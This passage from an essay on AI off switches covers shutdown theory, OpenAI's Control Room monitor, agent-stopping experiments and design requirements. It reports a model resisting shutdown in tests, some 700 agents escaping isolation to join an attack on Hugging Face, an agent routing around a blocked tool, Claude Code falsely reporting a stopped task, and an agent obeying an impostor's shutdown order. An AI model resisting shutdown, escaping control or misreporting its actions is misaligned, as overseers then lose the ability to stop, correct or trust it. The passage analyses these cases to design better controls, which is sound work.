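| 5% | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In the second case, deferring stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 2%. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by asking, so any chance of a mistaken shutdown gives it a reason to disable the switch.

Sometimes bypassing the person is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is as good as anyone's.

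A robot could be dangerous if its designers gave it a faulty objective and no doubt about that objective, because it would treat every attempt to stop it as a mistake by the human. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. In the paper's simulations, adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot more willing to defer but less valuable to its customers, and the loss in value grew with the number of actions available to it.

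The original paper assumed that people mostly get important decisions right and make more mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption. It worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a more serious limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's choice. If it has another source, it may do best to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Porter could lock its owner out, read the small print of the new policy and make the decision without her. The game also covers only a single decision, which the human makes before anything happens. People often press a real off switch after the agent has started, when some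 of the damage may already be permanent.

### A vendor in the robot's place

The same calculation can describe a vendor deciding whether to give its customers an off switch. This is only an analogy, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't make it, but they do consider a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers and knows how their needs vary only from market research.

Suppose an assistant is worth +10 to 90% of customers and −20 to the other 10%, perhaps because it interferes with software they need. If the vendor forces it on everyone, the average value per customer is 7. If the vendor provides a switch and everyone uses it correctly, the average is 9. If customers choose wrongly with probability e, the average is 9 − 11e, so the switch is worth providing as long as fewer than about 18% choose wrongly.

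The two kinds of mistake lower the average value by different amounts. If f is the share of satisfied customers who switch the assistant off by mistake, and m is the share of harmed customers who leave it on, the average value is 9 − 9f − 2m. If nobody touches the switch, f is 0 and m is 1, so the average is 7, the same as without a switch. Customers who ignore the setting are therefore no worse off for having it.

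The switch can be harmful only if people turn AI off when they should leave it on, and the available figures suggest that few people turn it off. About 1% of Firefox users turned off all AI. If 1% of this vendor's customers did the same, and all of them were wrong to do so, the average would fall by just 0.1.

Malware could raise f by switching off the component for people who want it on. The calculation also changes if the component protects other people, because the owner's U doesn't include harm to them. The analogy therefore supports an off switch for a writing assistant more strongly than one for antivirus software.

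The comparison also makes the vendor look more disinterested than it is. The robot in the game has no interests of its own, and the paper contrasts it with an employee, whose interests can differ from the employer's. A vendor is more like the employee because it earns money when customers leave the assistant on. It may therefore refuse to provide a switch that would benefit them, or persuade itself that hardly any customers are unhappy, rather than 10%.

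### Reasons to prevent a shutdown, or cause one

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to accept shutdown by making it unsure what people want. *Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) instead examined whether designers could adjust an agent's fixed goal so that the agent would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach at best produced an agent indifferent to whether it was switched off.

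One way to make an agent indifferent to shutdown is to give it a bonus for being shut down that equals what it would have gained by continuing. If Porter expects 7 from running, the bonus must also be 7. A bonus of 6 gives Porter a reason to block the switch, while a bonus of 8 gives it a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by frightening its owner into pressing the button. Even with a bonus of exactly 7, Porter has no reason to keep the switch working, so if the switch broke and repairing it took any effort, Porter would leave it broken.

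*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how interruptions affect an agent that learns by trial and error. For example, a cleaning robot might get a reward for each room it cleans, but its owner switches it off whenever it comes near the stairs. The robot might learn that rooms near the stairs earn it little reward and stop cleaning them, or learn to go there only when the owner is out. Orseau and Armstrong treated each interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to behave differently. They showed that some learning methods can then reach the same behaviour as they would without interruptions, if there are limits on how often the interruptions happen. These are *off-policy* methods, which can learn how good one way of acting is while the agent acts in another.

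That result keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept shutdown if it already understands the switch and can plan around it.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proved three theorems about how hard it is to make agents of that kind both useful and indifferent to whether their shutdown button is pressed. Under conditions that look harmless, such agents will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

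As a simplified example, suppose an agent is indifferent between being shut down after earning $1 and running on to earn $10. If it prefers more money to less and its preferences are consistent, it must prefer running on for $11 to being shut down with $1, so it has a reason to protect itself from the shutdown button. If it would instead keep $2 after a shutdown, it must prefer the shutdown to running on for $10. Changing either amount alone ends the indifference, and a useful agent will constantly face different amounts. Thornley also showed that patience makes the problem worse, because the more an agent values the distant future, the more it will give up now to control the button.

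These results describe idealised agents that rank outcomes consistently. The language models behind today's assistants don't calculate a utility for every action, so the theorems don't predict what any particular product will do. But designers who want agents to pursue goals competently over weeks are moving towards the kind the theorems describe. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, including an OpenAI model that the safety firm Palisade Research examined (Macao News' *ChatGPT's latest model refused an order to shut itself down* (2025)).

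### Five differences

| | Switching off a component | Shutting down a deployed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Usually passive | Possibly strategic |
| Number | One machine or account | Many running copies |
| Location | The owner's device, and sometimes the vendor's servers | Data centres, often belonging to several companies |
| Authority | The owner, an administrator or the account holder | The provider, its cloud hosts, courts and governments |
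| Harm from stopping | Falls mostly on the person who switches it off | Falls on everyone who relies on the model |

A passive component can be hard to switch off or remove even though it isn't trying to resist, like the Chrome model file that kept coming back. Engineers can find such problems by testing, and a component that has stopped properly in a hundred tests will probably stop the next time too. For a strategic system, the same results are weaker evidence, because it might shut down when it detects a test but resist in real use. Many computer agents fall between the two. When Gemini CLI got around its blocked file tool, it may simply have found another way to finish its task.

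The number of copies matters because copies can act together. Perez describes an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it couldn't switch off the agents and didn't know who could. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

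Whether shutting down a laptop stops an AI depends on where the AI runs. A model that runs entirely on the laptop will stop, but an agent that runs in a browser on the vendor's servers, as ChatGPT's agent mode does, may keep running without the owner being able to see it.

A user's switch ends one deployment, but the model keeps running for everyone else. Even a provider can't fully recall a model whose files the public has downloaded, because the copies run on other people's machines. The switch also doesn't undo what the agent has already sent. If Porter has emailed the landlord to end the lease, the email stays in the landlord's inbox after the user switches Porter off.

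A provider also decides on behalf of other people. Shutting down its model may interrupt a hospital's paperwork and a student's essay at the same time, without either having a say.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

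The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The withdrawal was closest to disabling among the six meanings of "off", since the company kept the models and could turn them back on.

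The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process.

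Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including ones from other companies, could find the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic wanted its products back, but if its tests were sound, the shutdown did little to stop attackers from finding those particular flaws, because they could have switched to another model. The government may also have been worried about what else the bypass might allow, and the published evidence doesn't settle that.

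The models came back in stages. On June 26, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Perez notes that the restart happened step by step and depended on evidence, and that current AI laws almost entirely neglect how a stopped system is restarted.

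The episode shows that a provider's switch can cut off more people than intended. The government wanted to exclude one group of people, but Anthropic couldn't tell who belonged to it, so everyone lost access. Someone who turns off the assistant on her own laptop doesn't cut off other users.

### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a switch for models that it is still training and testing. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs on the company's research computers and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out its wider safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), these include the 35-second limit and an automatic stop for any job whose model is detected reaching the internet.

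凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The job must send a request to OpenAI's servers to run the model for each step, so the servers check its permission and reject the next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers keep a temporary copy of each permission and don't check constantly for changes. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

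This design makes it much less important whether the model would comply with a shutdown request, because the model can't produce its next output without the servers. That assumes it can't tamper with the servers or copy itself to other ones. If Control Room fails, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers until it is working again. A research lab can accept that because it would mainly lose experiments, but a hospital that relied on an AI system during surgery might not be able to.

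Thirty-five seconds is fast for a training run that lasts weeks, but slow for an agent with file access. At the rate alleged in the Claude Code case, an agent would delete about 16,000 files in that time. The 35 seconds also start only after a person or the monitor triggers the intervention, and getting to that point may take much longer. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, writes that OpenAI had reason to revise its procedures after an alert failed to trigger the expected stop.

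Control Room covers OpenAI's most advanced research jobs, and the company is extending it to others. It doesn't cover the public's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI told reporters that its public services run on a more centralised system with separate arrangements for taking models down. Ordinary users have no control over Control Room or those arrangements.

### What do users' switches add?

A user can switch off an assistant that harms them even when it is valuable enough on average that the provider would keep it running. In the vendor example, the assistant had an average value of 7 per customer, so a provider that must choose one setting for all customers will leave it on, even though it harms 10% of them. Individual switches raise the average to as much as 9, because the customers it harms can turn it off without taking it away from anyone else.

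The provider's switch is better when a component suddenly becomes bad for nearly everyone. Suppose a faulty update lowers the component's average value to customers from 7 to −5. The provider can raise it to 0 by switching the component off for every customer at once, including those who are asleep or haven't noticed the problem. If only half of the customers switched it off themselves, the other half would still be worse off than without it.

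The owner often knows more about her own case than the provider or a government agency does. She knows that the electricity bill Porter is about to pay is for her old flat. The provider sees at most a normal payment to a real company, and no government agency is watching. With her own switch, she can also act before the provider does, which Comet's users could not do.

Users' switches can also make a provider's shutdown less harmful. A firm that sometimes runs with its AI assistant off learns which jobs depend on it and keeps staff who can do them without it. If the government then orders the model offline on a Friday evening, as it did in June 2026, the firm can keep working, while a firm whose software requires the assistant has to stop. Regulators and providers might also be quicker to shut down a dangerous model if they knew most customers could manage without it.

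Switching off a component also limits how many machines a failure can harm. If a fifth of owners have turned off an agent and revoked its access before a bad update arrives, the update can harm at most four-fifths of the machines it would otherwise have reached. The reduction is only as large as the share of people who use the switch, which may be a few percent, as with Firefox.

Letting users switch off components does little against a model that people deliberately use to cause harm. A criminal using an AI system to break into banks will leave it on, however many other people turn theirs off. If the owner of one laptop disabled her assistant, that would barely affect a strategic AI running in several data centres. In both cases, someone has to stop the model where it runs, which the laptop owner can't do.

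## Can an off switch serve the owner without serving an attacker?

An off switch that needs only a click works for an intruder in the owner's account as well as for the owner. But the intruder is usually somewhere else, so the switch can require something that only a person at the machine can do, such as holding down a physical button. Apple, Google and PC makers already protect some security settings this way. None of these settings controls an AI component, but a vendor could protect an AI off switch in the same way.

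### Controls that need a person at the machine

System Integrity Protection (SIP) keeps programs from changing critical parts of macOS, and it is on by default. To turn it off on a Mac with one of Apple's own processors, the owner has to:

1. shut the Mac down, then press and hold the power button until it enters recovery mode, a small separate system for repairs;
2. choose Options and log in as a user with authority over the Mac's security settings;
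3. open Terminal, the command-line program, and enter a command;
4. accept a downgrade to Permissive Security, the Mac's lowest security level, and restart.

Users can turn SIP back on the same way, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Controlling System Integrity Protection using csrutil* (2024), which advises leaving it fully on unless there is a very good reason not to.

Malware can send commands and may have stolen the owner's password, but it can't press the power button. Apple therefore allows changes to System Integrity Protection (SIP) only after a single long press of that button. An ordinary recovery mode isn't enough, because software can restart a Mac in it. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, checks how the Mac started and who has logged in. Asahi Linux's *Apple Silicon Platform Security*, from a project that runs Linux on Macs, describes the same two checks.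 Together they stop a thief who lacks the password and a remote intruder who has it.

Few owners need to turn SIP off. Apple warns that doing so makes the kernel much easier to compromise, partly because the Mac stops checking the signatures of kernel extensions. Apple also left Permissive Security out of its graphical settings tool, so the owner has to select it from the command line, which many people have never used.

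The person holding the power button may not be the computer's owner. The US military's security guide for Macs requires a password on recovery mode, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must enable Recovery Lock* (2026). An employee without the password then can't reach these controls by holding the button.

Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, normally accept only software that Google has signed. Owners can switch to developer mode to run other software. According to *Developer Mode*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind ChromeOS, the designers wanted to protect inexperienced users and still let developers install any operating system. They expected developers who couldn't do this to look for holes in the security checks instead.

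To put a Chromebook Pixel into developer mode, the owner holds down Escape and Refresh, presses the power button, then presses Ctrl+D at the recovery screen and confirms the change. The University of Oregon's *Developer Mode* notes that the screen doesn't mention Ctrl+D, so she has to know about it already. In Chromium's design, the laptop then erases the owner's data during a five-minute delay. Every time it starts in developer mode, it shows a warning and offers an easy way to return to normal mode.

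The designers considered a remote attacker the most dangerous kind, because one attack could reach many laptops, so they required that no software be able to turn on developer mode. The delay guards against someone who finds a laptop unattended in a coffee shop. It makes tampering take about as long as opening the case and replacing a chip, which they thought possible in as little as five minutes. They accepted that they could not stop an attacker with a soldering iron and enough time.

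This control doesn't inconvenience an ordinary user unless she wants to use it. Using it erases the laptop, so she loses any data she hasn't backed up, and switching back erases it again. A separate guide, Chromium's *Developer mode*, adds that an administrator can block the mode on an organisation's managed devices.

Most PCs have a similar off switch for Secure Boot, the firmware check on start-up software. Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 required PC makers to let a physically present user turn it off in the firmware menus, and prohibited them from letting software do so. Linux Magazine's *UEFI Developments* quotes the rule, which excluded devices with ARM processors. It also quotes a critic's objection that requiring people to change firmware settings would restrict Linux to more technically skilled users. A 2020 Fedora mailing-list post quotes later rules that made the off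 switch optional on some locked-down devices.

Microsoft's *Disabling Secure Boot* partly supports the critic. The steps for turning Secure Boot off vary by manufacturer, and the menus are designed for advanced users. A user who installs other software or hardware after turning it off may need to restore the PC to its factory state to turn it back on.

A physical control protects only the switch, and attackers may find a way around it. The PC maker's platform key can also turn off Secure Boot, according to Microsoft, so owners depend on the maker to keep that key secret. NSA describes PKFail, in which some makers shipped devices with test keys. Some of those keys were already public, and attackers could use them to bypass Secure Boot. The BlackLotus malware instead bypassed Secure Boot through a flaw in the program that starts Windows.

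Vendors shouldn't simply copy these controls for AI. It may be reasonable to erase a laptop before letting an unknown operating system run on it, but nobody should have to erase a laptop to turn off a writing assistant. SIP, Secure Boot and the Chromebook's signature checks are protections, so their designers made them hard to turn off. They are often much easier to restore. For example, pressing the space bar on a Chromebook in developer mode starts the process of turning its signature checks back on.

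An assistant that can read files and spend money should be easy to turn off and harder to turn on, because intruders usually have more to gain from turning it on than off.

### Why is stopping an agent harder than closing a program?

Closing a word processor usually ends everything it was doing, but an AI agent starts other programs, schedules tasks and uses accounts on remote servers, and any of this activity can continue after the agent has closed.

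In experiment E12, Li and colleagues tested the simplest case, a background task on the same machine, with three coding agents: Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They tried to stop a task by its identification number, using whatever mechanism each product offered. A script issued the commands in place of the AI model, so the results did not depend on whether a model would cooperate. The team then checked which processes were still running instead of relying on the agent's report.

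| Product | What happened when the team tried to stop a task |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI | Stopped precisely the right task by sending Ctrl+C to its terminal session |
| Gemini CLI | Could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them |

Each product behaved the same way in all five runs. Li and colleagues traced this kind of failure to the identification number, which can refer to a *wrapper*, a small program that launches the real one. If the agent ends only the wrapper, the real program keeps running, and Linux makes *init*, the first process on the machine, its new parent. Claude Code had also deleted the task from its list, so the user could no longer find the surviving process there and try again to stop it.

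The experiment tested the products' own commands for stopping a task, not quitting the agent or shutting down the computer. A user could also end the surviving process with the operating system's tools if she knew which process to look for. Li and colleagues notified the vendors, who may since have changed these products.

Fixing this fault should not be difficult. Linux and Windows can both put a program and everything it starts into one group and end the whole group at once. Li and colleagues recommend that a stop cover a process and all its descendants, and that the system then verify the stop.

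Ending every process doesn't remove the schedules and other triggers that Pirch and colleagues describe, so the agent may start again later. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, a scheduled task in Claude Code was still there after they resumed a session, although it didn't run during the 200 seconds they watched.

Jobs in the cloud don't depend on the laptop. If Porter has started an overnight comparison of insurance prices on a server, the comparison will continue after the owner closes the lid. Any process still running on the laptop may also have working credentials. Li and colleagues found that, under all three coding agents, one process could read secrets, such as API keys, from the settings of another process belonging to the same user.

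The order of the steps matters too. If Porter's owner ends the agent's process first, a schedule may restart it before she has finished. If she revokes its cloud login first, Porter can no longer cancel its own cloud job. A well-designed switch would block new actions and new starts, end the local processes, cancel the cloud jobs, and then revoke the credentials. It would do all of this with the owner's authority, not the agent's. If an attacker already has a copy of the login token, the switch should revoke it first, so the cloud service must give the owner another way to cancel the job.

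An off switch can be unreliable even when each of its steps is reliable. If it has to stop five separate things, and each step works 95% of the time independently of the others, all five will work only about 77% of the time, so the owner needs to know which steps failed.

### Who sent the stop request?

An agent can also obey the wrong person. In early 2026, researchers tested agents that took instructions through the chat service Discord. One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris. A researcher playing the attacker changed another account's display name to "Chris". In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number was not its owner's and refused to obey.

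The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. This time Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. It complied with a request to shut down the system, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and let the impostor reassign administrator access. Summer Yue's agent had the opposite problem of ignoring its real owner. Ash's compliance shows that stop requests also need authentication, so that an impostor can't use them.

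A stop command can be both authenticated and fast. Someone who has unlocked her laptop has already shown who she is, so a stop button on its screen can work with one press. A phone that the owner has paired with the agent can send the command just as quickly. The system should check the phone's cryptographic key rather than its name, because the key is much harder to copy.

Letting anyone stop an agent can be risky, because stopping it can cause harm. Perez points out that even stopping an escalator isn't always safe, since a sudden stop can injure the riders. Pausing an agent unnecessarily while it sorts holiday photos does no harm, but pausing it while it moves a company's website to a new server could take the site offline. Removing an agent by mistake is usually more harmful still, because the owner may lose the agent's memory and settings.

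### The two switches on the Boeing 737

A switch can also turn off too much. On a Boeing 737, pilots use electric thumb switches to move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that helps push the plane's nose up or down. This adjustment is called trim. Automatic systems can also move the stabiliser, and if it starts moving when it shouldn't, the pilots can turn off its electric motor with two cutout switches.

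On the 737 NG, the model before the 737 MAX, one of the two cutout switches cut off the pilots' thumb switches and the other cut off the automatic systems. A pilot could therefore turn off the automation and still use electric trim. On the MAX, Boeing changed the wiring so that either switch cut off both. After using either one, the pilots had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

The MAX also had a new automatic system, MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS several times. The pilots used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also took away their electric trim. The plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the pilots turned the electric trim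 back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

Boeing said the new wiring matched its existing procedure, which already required pilots to use both switches. On the older model, a crew who followed that procedure would also have lost electric trim, but a crew who understood the fault could have cut off only the automation. The MAX's pilots did not have that option, though nobody can know whether the pilots of Flight 302 would have thought of it in time.

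The automation had caused the damage with equipment that the pilots then needed to repair it. Similarly, a computer owner who stops Porter halfway through paying her bills still needs to see the payment history and cancel any wrong transfer. A switch that shut down the whole payment app would stop Porter but leave her unable to do either.

### What should the switch do?

These cases suggest nine requirements for an AI agent with deep privileges:

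1. Something outside the agent should enforce the stop. Computer scientists call such a check a *reference monitor* if the program can't bypass or alter it and it is simple enough to verify. Li and colleagues argue that an instruction in the agent's prompt meets none of these conditions. A setting that the agent can edit isn't much better, and in their least restrictive mode, all three coding agents could write to their own settings files.

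2. A temporary stop should be easy. It should take one action, with no special phrase to remember and no explanation to give. The operating system could reserve a key combination for it, as Windows does with Ctrl+Alt+Delete, which ordinary programs can't intercept.

3. Removal should require authentication, because it can destroy the agent's memory and the owner's settings. A password is enough for an ordinary assistant. For a component in the kernel or firmware, the system could also require someone to be at the machine.

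4. The switch should deal with the agent's credentials. A short pause can suspend them. Disabling or removing the agent should revoke them at each service that issued them.

5. The agent should end in a safe state. Li and colleagues found that users can kill an agent but can't ask it to stop and give it time to finish. An interrupted agent may also repeat an irreversible step when it resumes, such as sending the same payment twice. The system could allow a few seconds to finish or undo the current step, block every new one, and end the agent when the time runs out.

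6. The logs should survive. Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own session records in their least restrictive mode, so the system needs to keep a record that the agent can't change. The owner will need it to find out what to repair, and she should be able to delete it afterwards.

7. The owner should see what has stopped and what hasn't. The operating system should check this for itself, since an agent can wrongly report success. Even a system's own report can be false if an attacker has got far enough into it. PCs with BlackLotus, according to NSA, reported that Secure Boot was active and enforcing when it had lost access to the lists of software it should allow or block.

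8. "Off" should stay off after an update or a restart. The updater should not enable a disabled component, move it to a new name with a new setting, or restore its old permissions.

9. Security functions should have their own switch, so that an owner who turns off an assistant keeps her malware scanner.

Some of these requirements conflict. Giving an agent time to reach a safe state also gives a hijacked agent time to do harm, so the owner needs a way to stop the agent immediately. A full log can contain private messages, which is a good reason to record that the agent sent an email without copying the text.

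### Three designs and four problems

Vendors could meet many of these requirements with different switches. A *settings toggle* is an on-off setting in the user's account. A *physical-presence control* requires the owner to restart the machine, hold down a button and enter a password. A *vendor-only switch* is one the company operates from its own servers. The table compares how well each works when malware is running in the owner's account, when a faulty component keeps restarting the machine, when an agent is out of control, and when someone pressures the user.

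| Problem | Settings toggle | Physical-presence control | Vendor-only switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Weak, because malware may be able to change the setting in either direction | Strong, because software can't press the button | Strong on the device, but a break-in at the vendor could affect every customer |
| Restart loop | Fails if the owner can't reach the settings | Works if it runs before the faulty component and she has the necessary passwords | Usually fails, because the device can't stay connected |
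| Runaway agent | Fast, if something outside the agent enforces it | Slow, and doesn't reach cloud jobs | Can reach the vendor's cloud jobs, but only after the vendor notices |
| Coerced user | Takes seconds, which helps a scammer but also someone who needs to turn off an assistant discreetly | Gives her time to reconsider, but is hard to use discreetly | Prevents a forced switch-off, but gives her no way to turn the component off herself |

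The settings toggle is the best of the three for everyday use, and vendors can correct its main weakness. Tamper protection already keeps most programs from changing an antivirus product's settings, and the same technique could protect an assistant's toggle. The toggle can't help with a restart loop like the one CrowdStrike's faulty file caused, so a deeply privileged component also needs an off switch in the recovery system.

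The physical-presence control is too slow to stop a runaway agent. An owner can force the laptop off within seconds by holding down the power button, but this also ends everything else she was doing, leaves cloud jobs running, and may let the agent restart when the laptop does. The physical-presence control is better suited to repairing a machine that won't start, or to removing a component that an attacker would like to remove with malware.

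Someone may coerce a user into turning a component off or into leaving it on. If a phone scammer wants a woman to turn off her malware scanner, a slow control helps, because she has time to become suspicious while the laptop restarts. But if a controlling partner insists that she leave on an assistant that summarises all her messages, she needs a quick and quiet way to turn it off, and a restart with a warning screen could put her in danger. No single setting suits both cases, which is another reason to give the scanner and the assistant separate switches.

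A laptop could combine the three designs. One key combination would pause all agents. A toggle would disable the assistant, and turning it back on would require the owner's password. The recovery system would let the owner disable or remove any deeply privileged component, including the malware scanner. The vendor could switch off the assistant on every laptop after a bad update, but could not switch it on for someone who had disabled it.

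Most of this would also work at a company, where disabling the scanner or removing a component would require the administrator's password instead of the employee's. The employee could still pause an agent acting in her name. But the combination would not protect an owner from someone who has both her laptop and her password, and neither does Apple's control for SIP.
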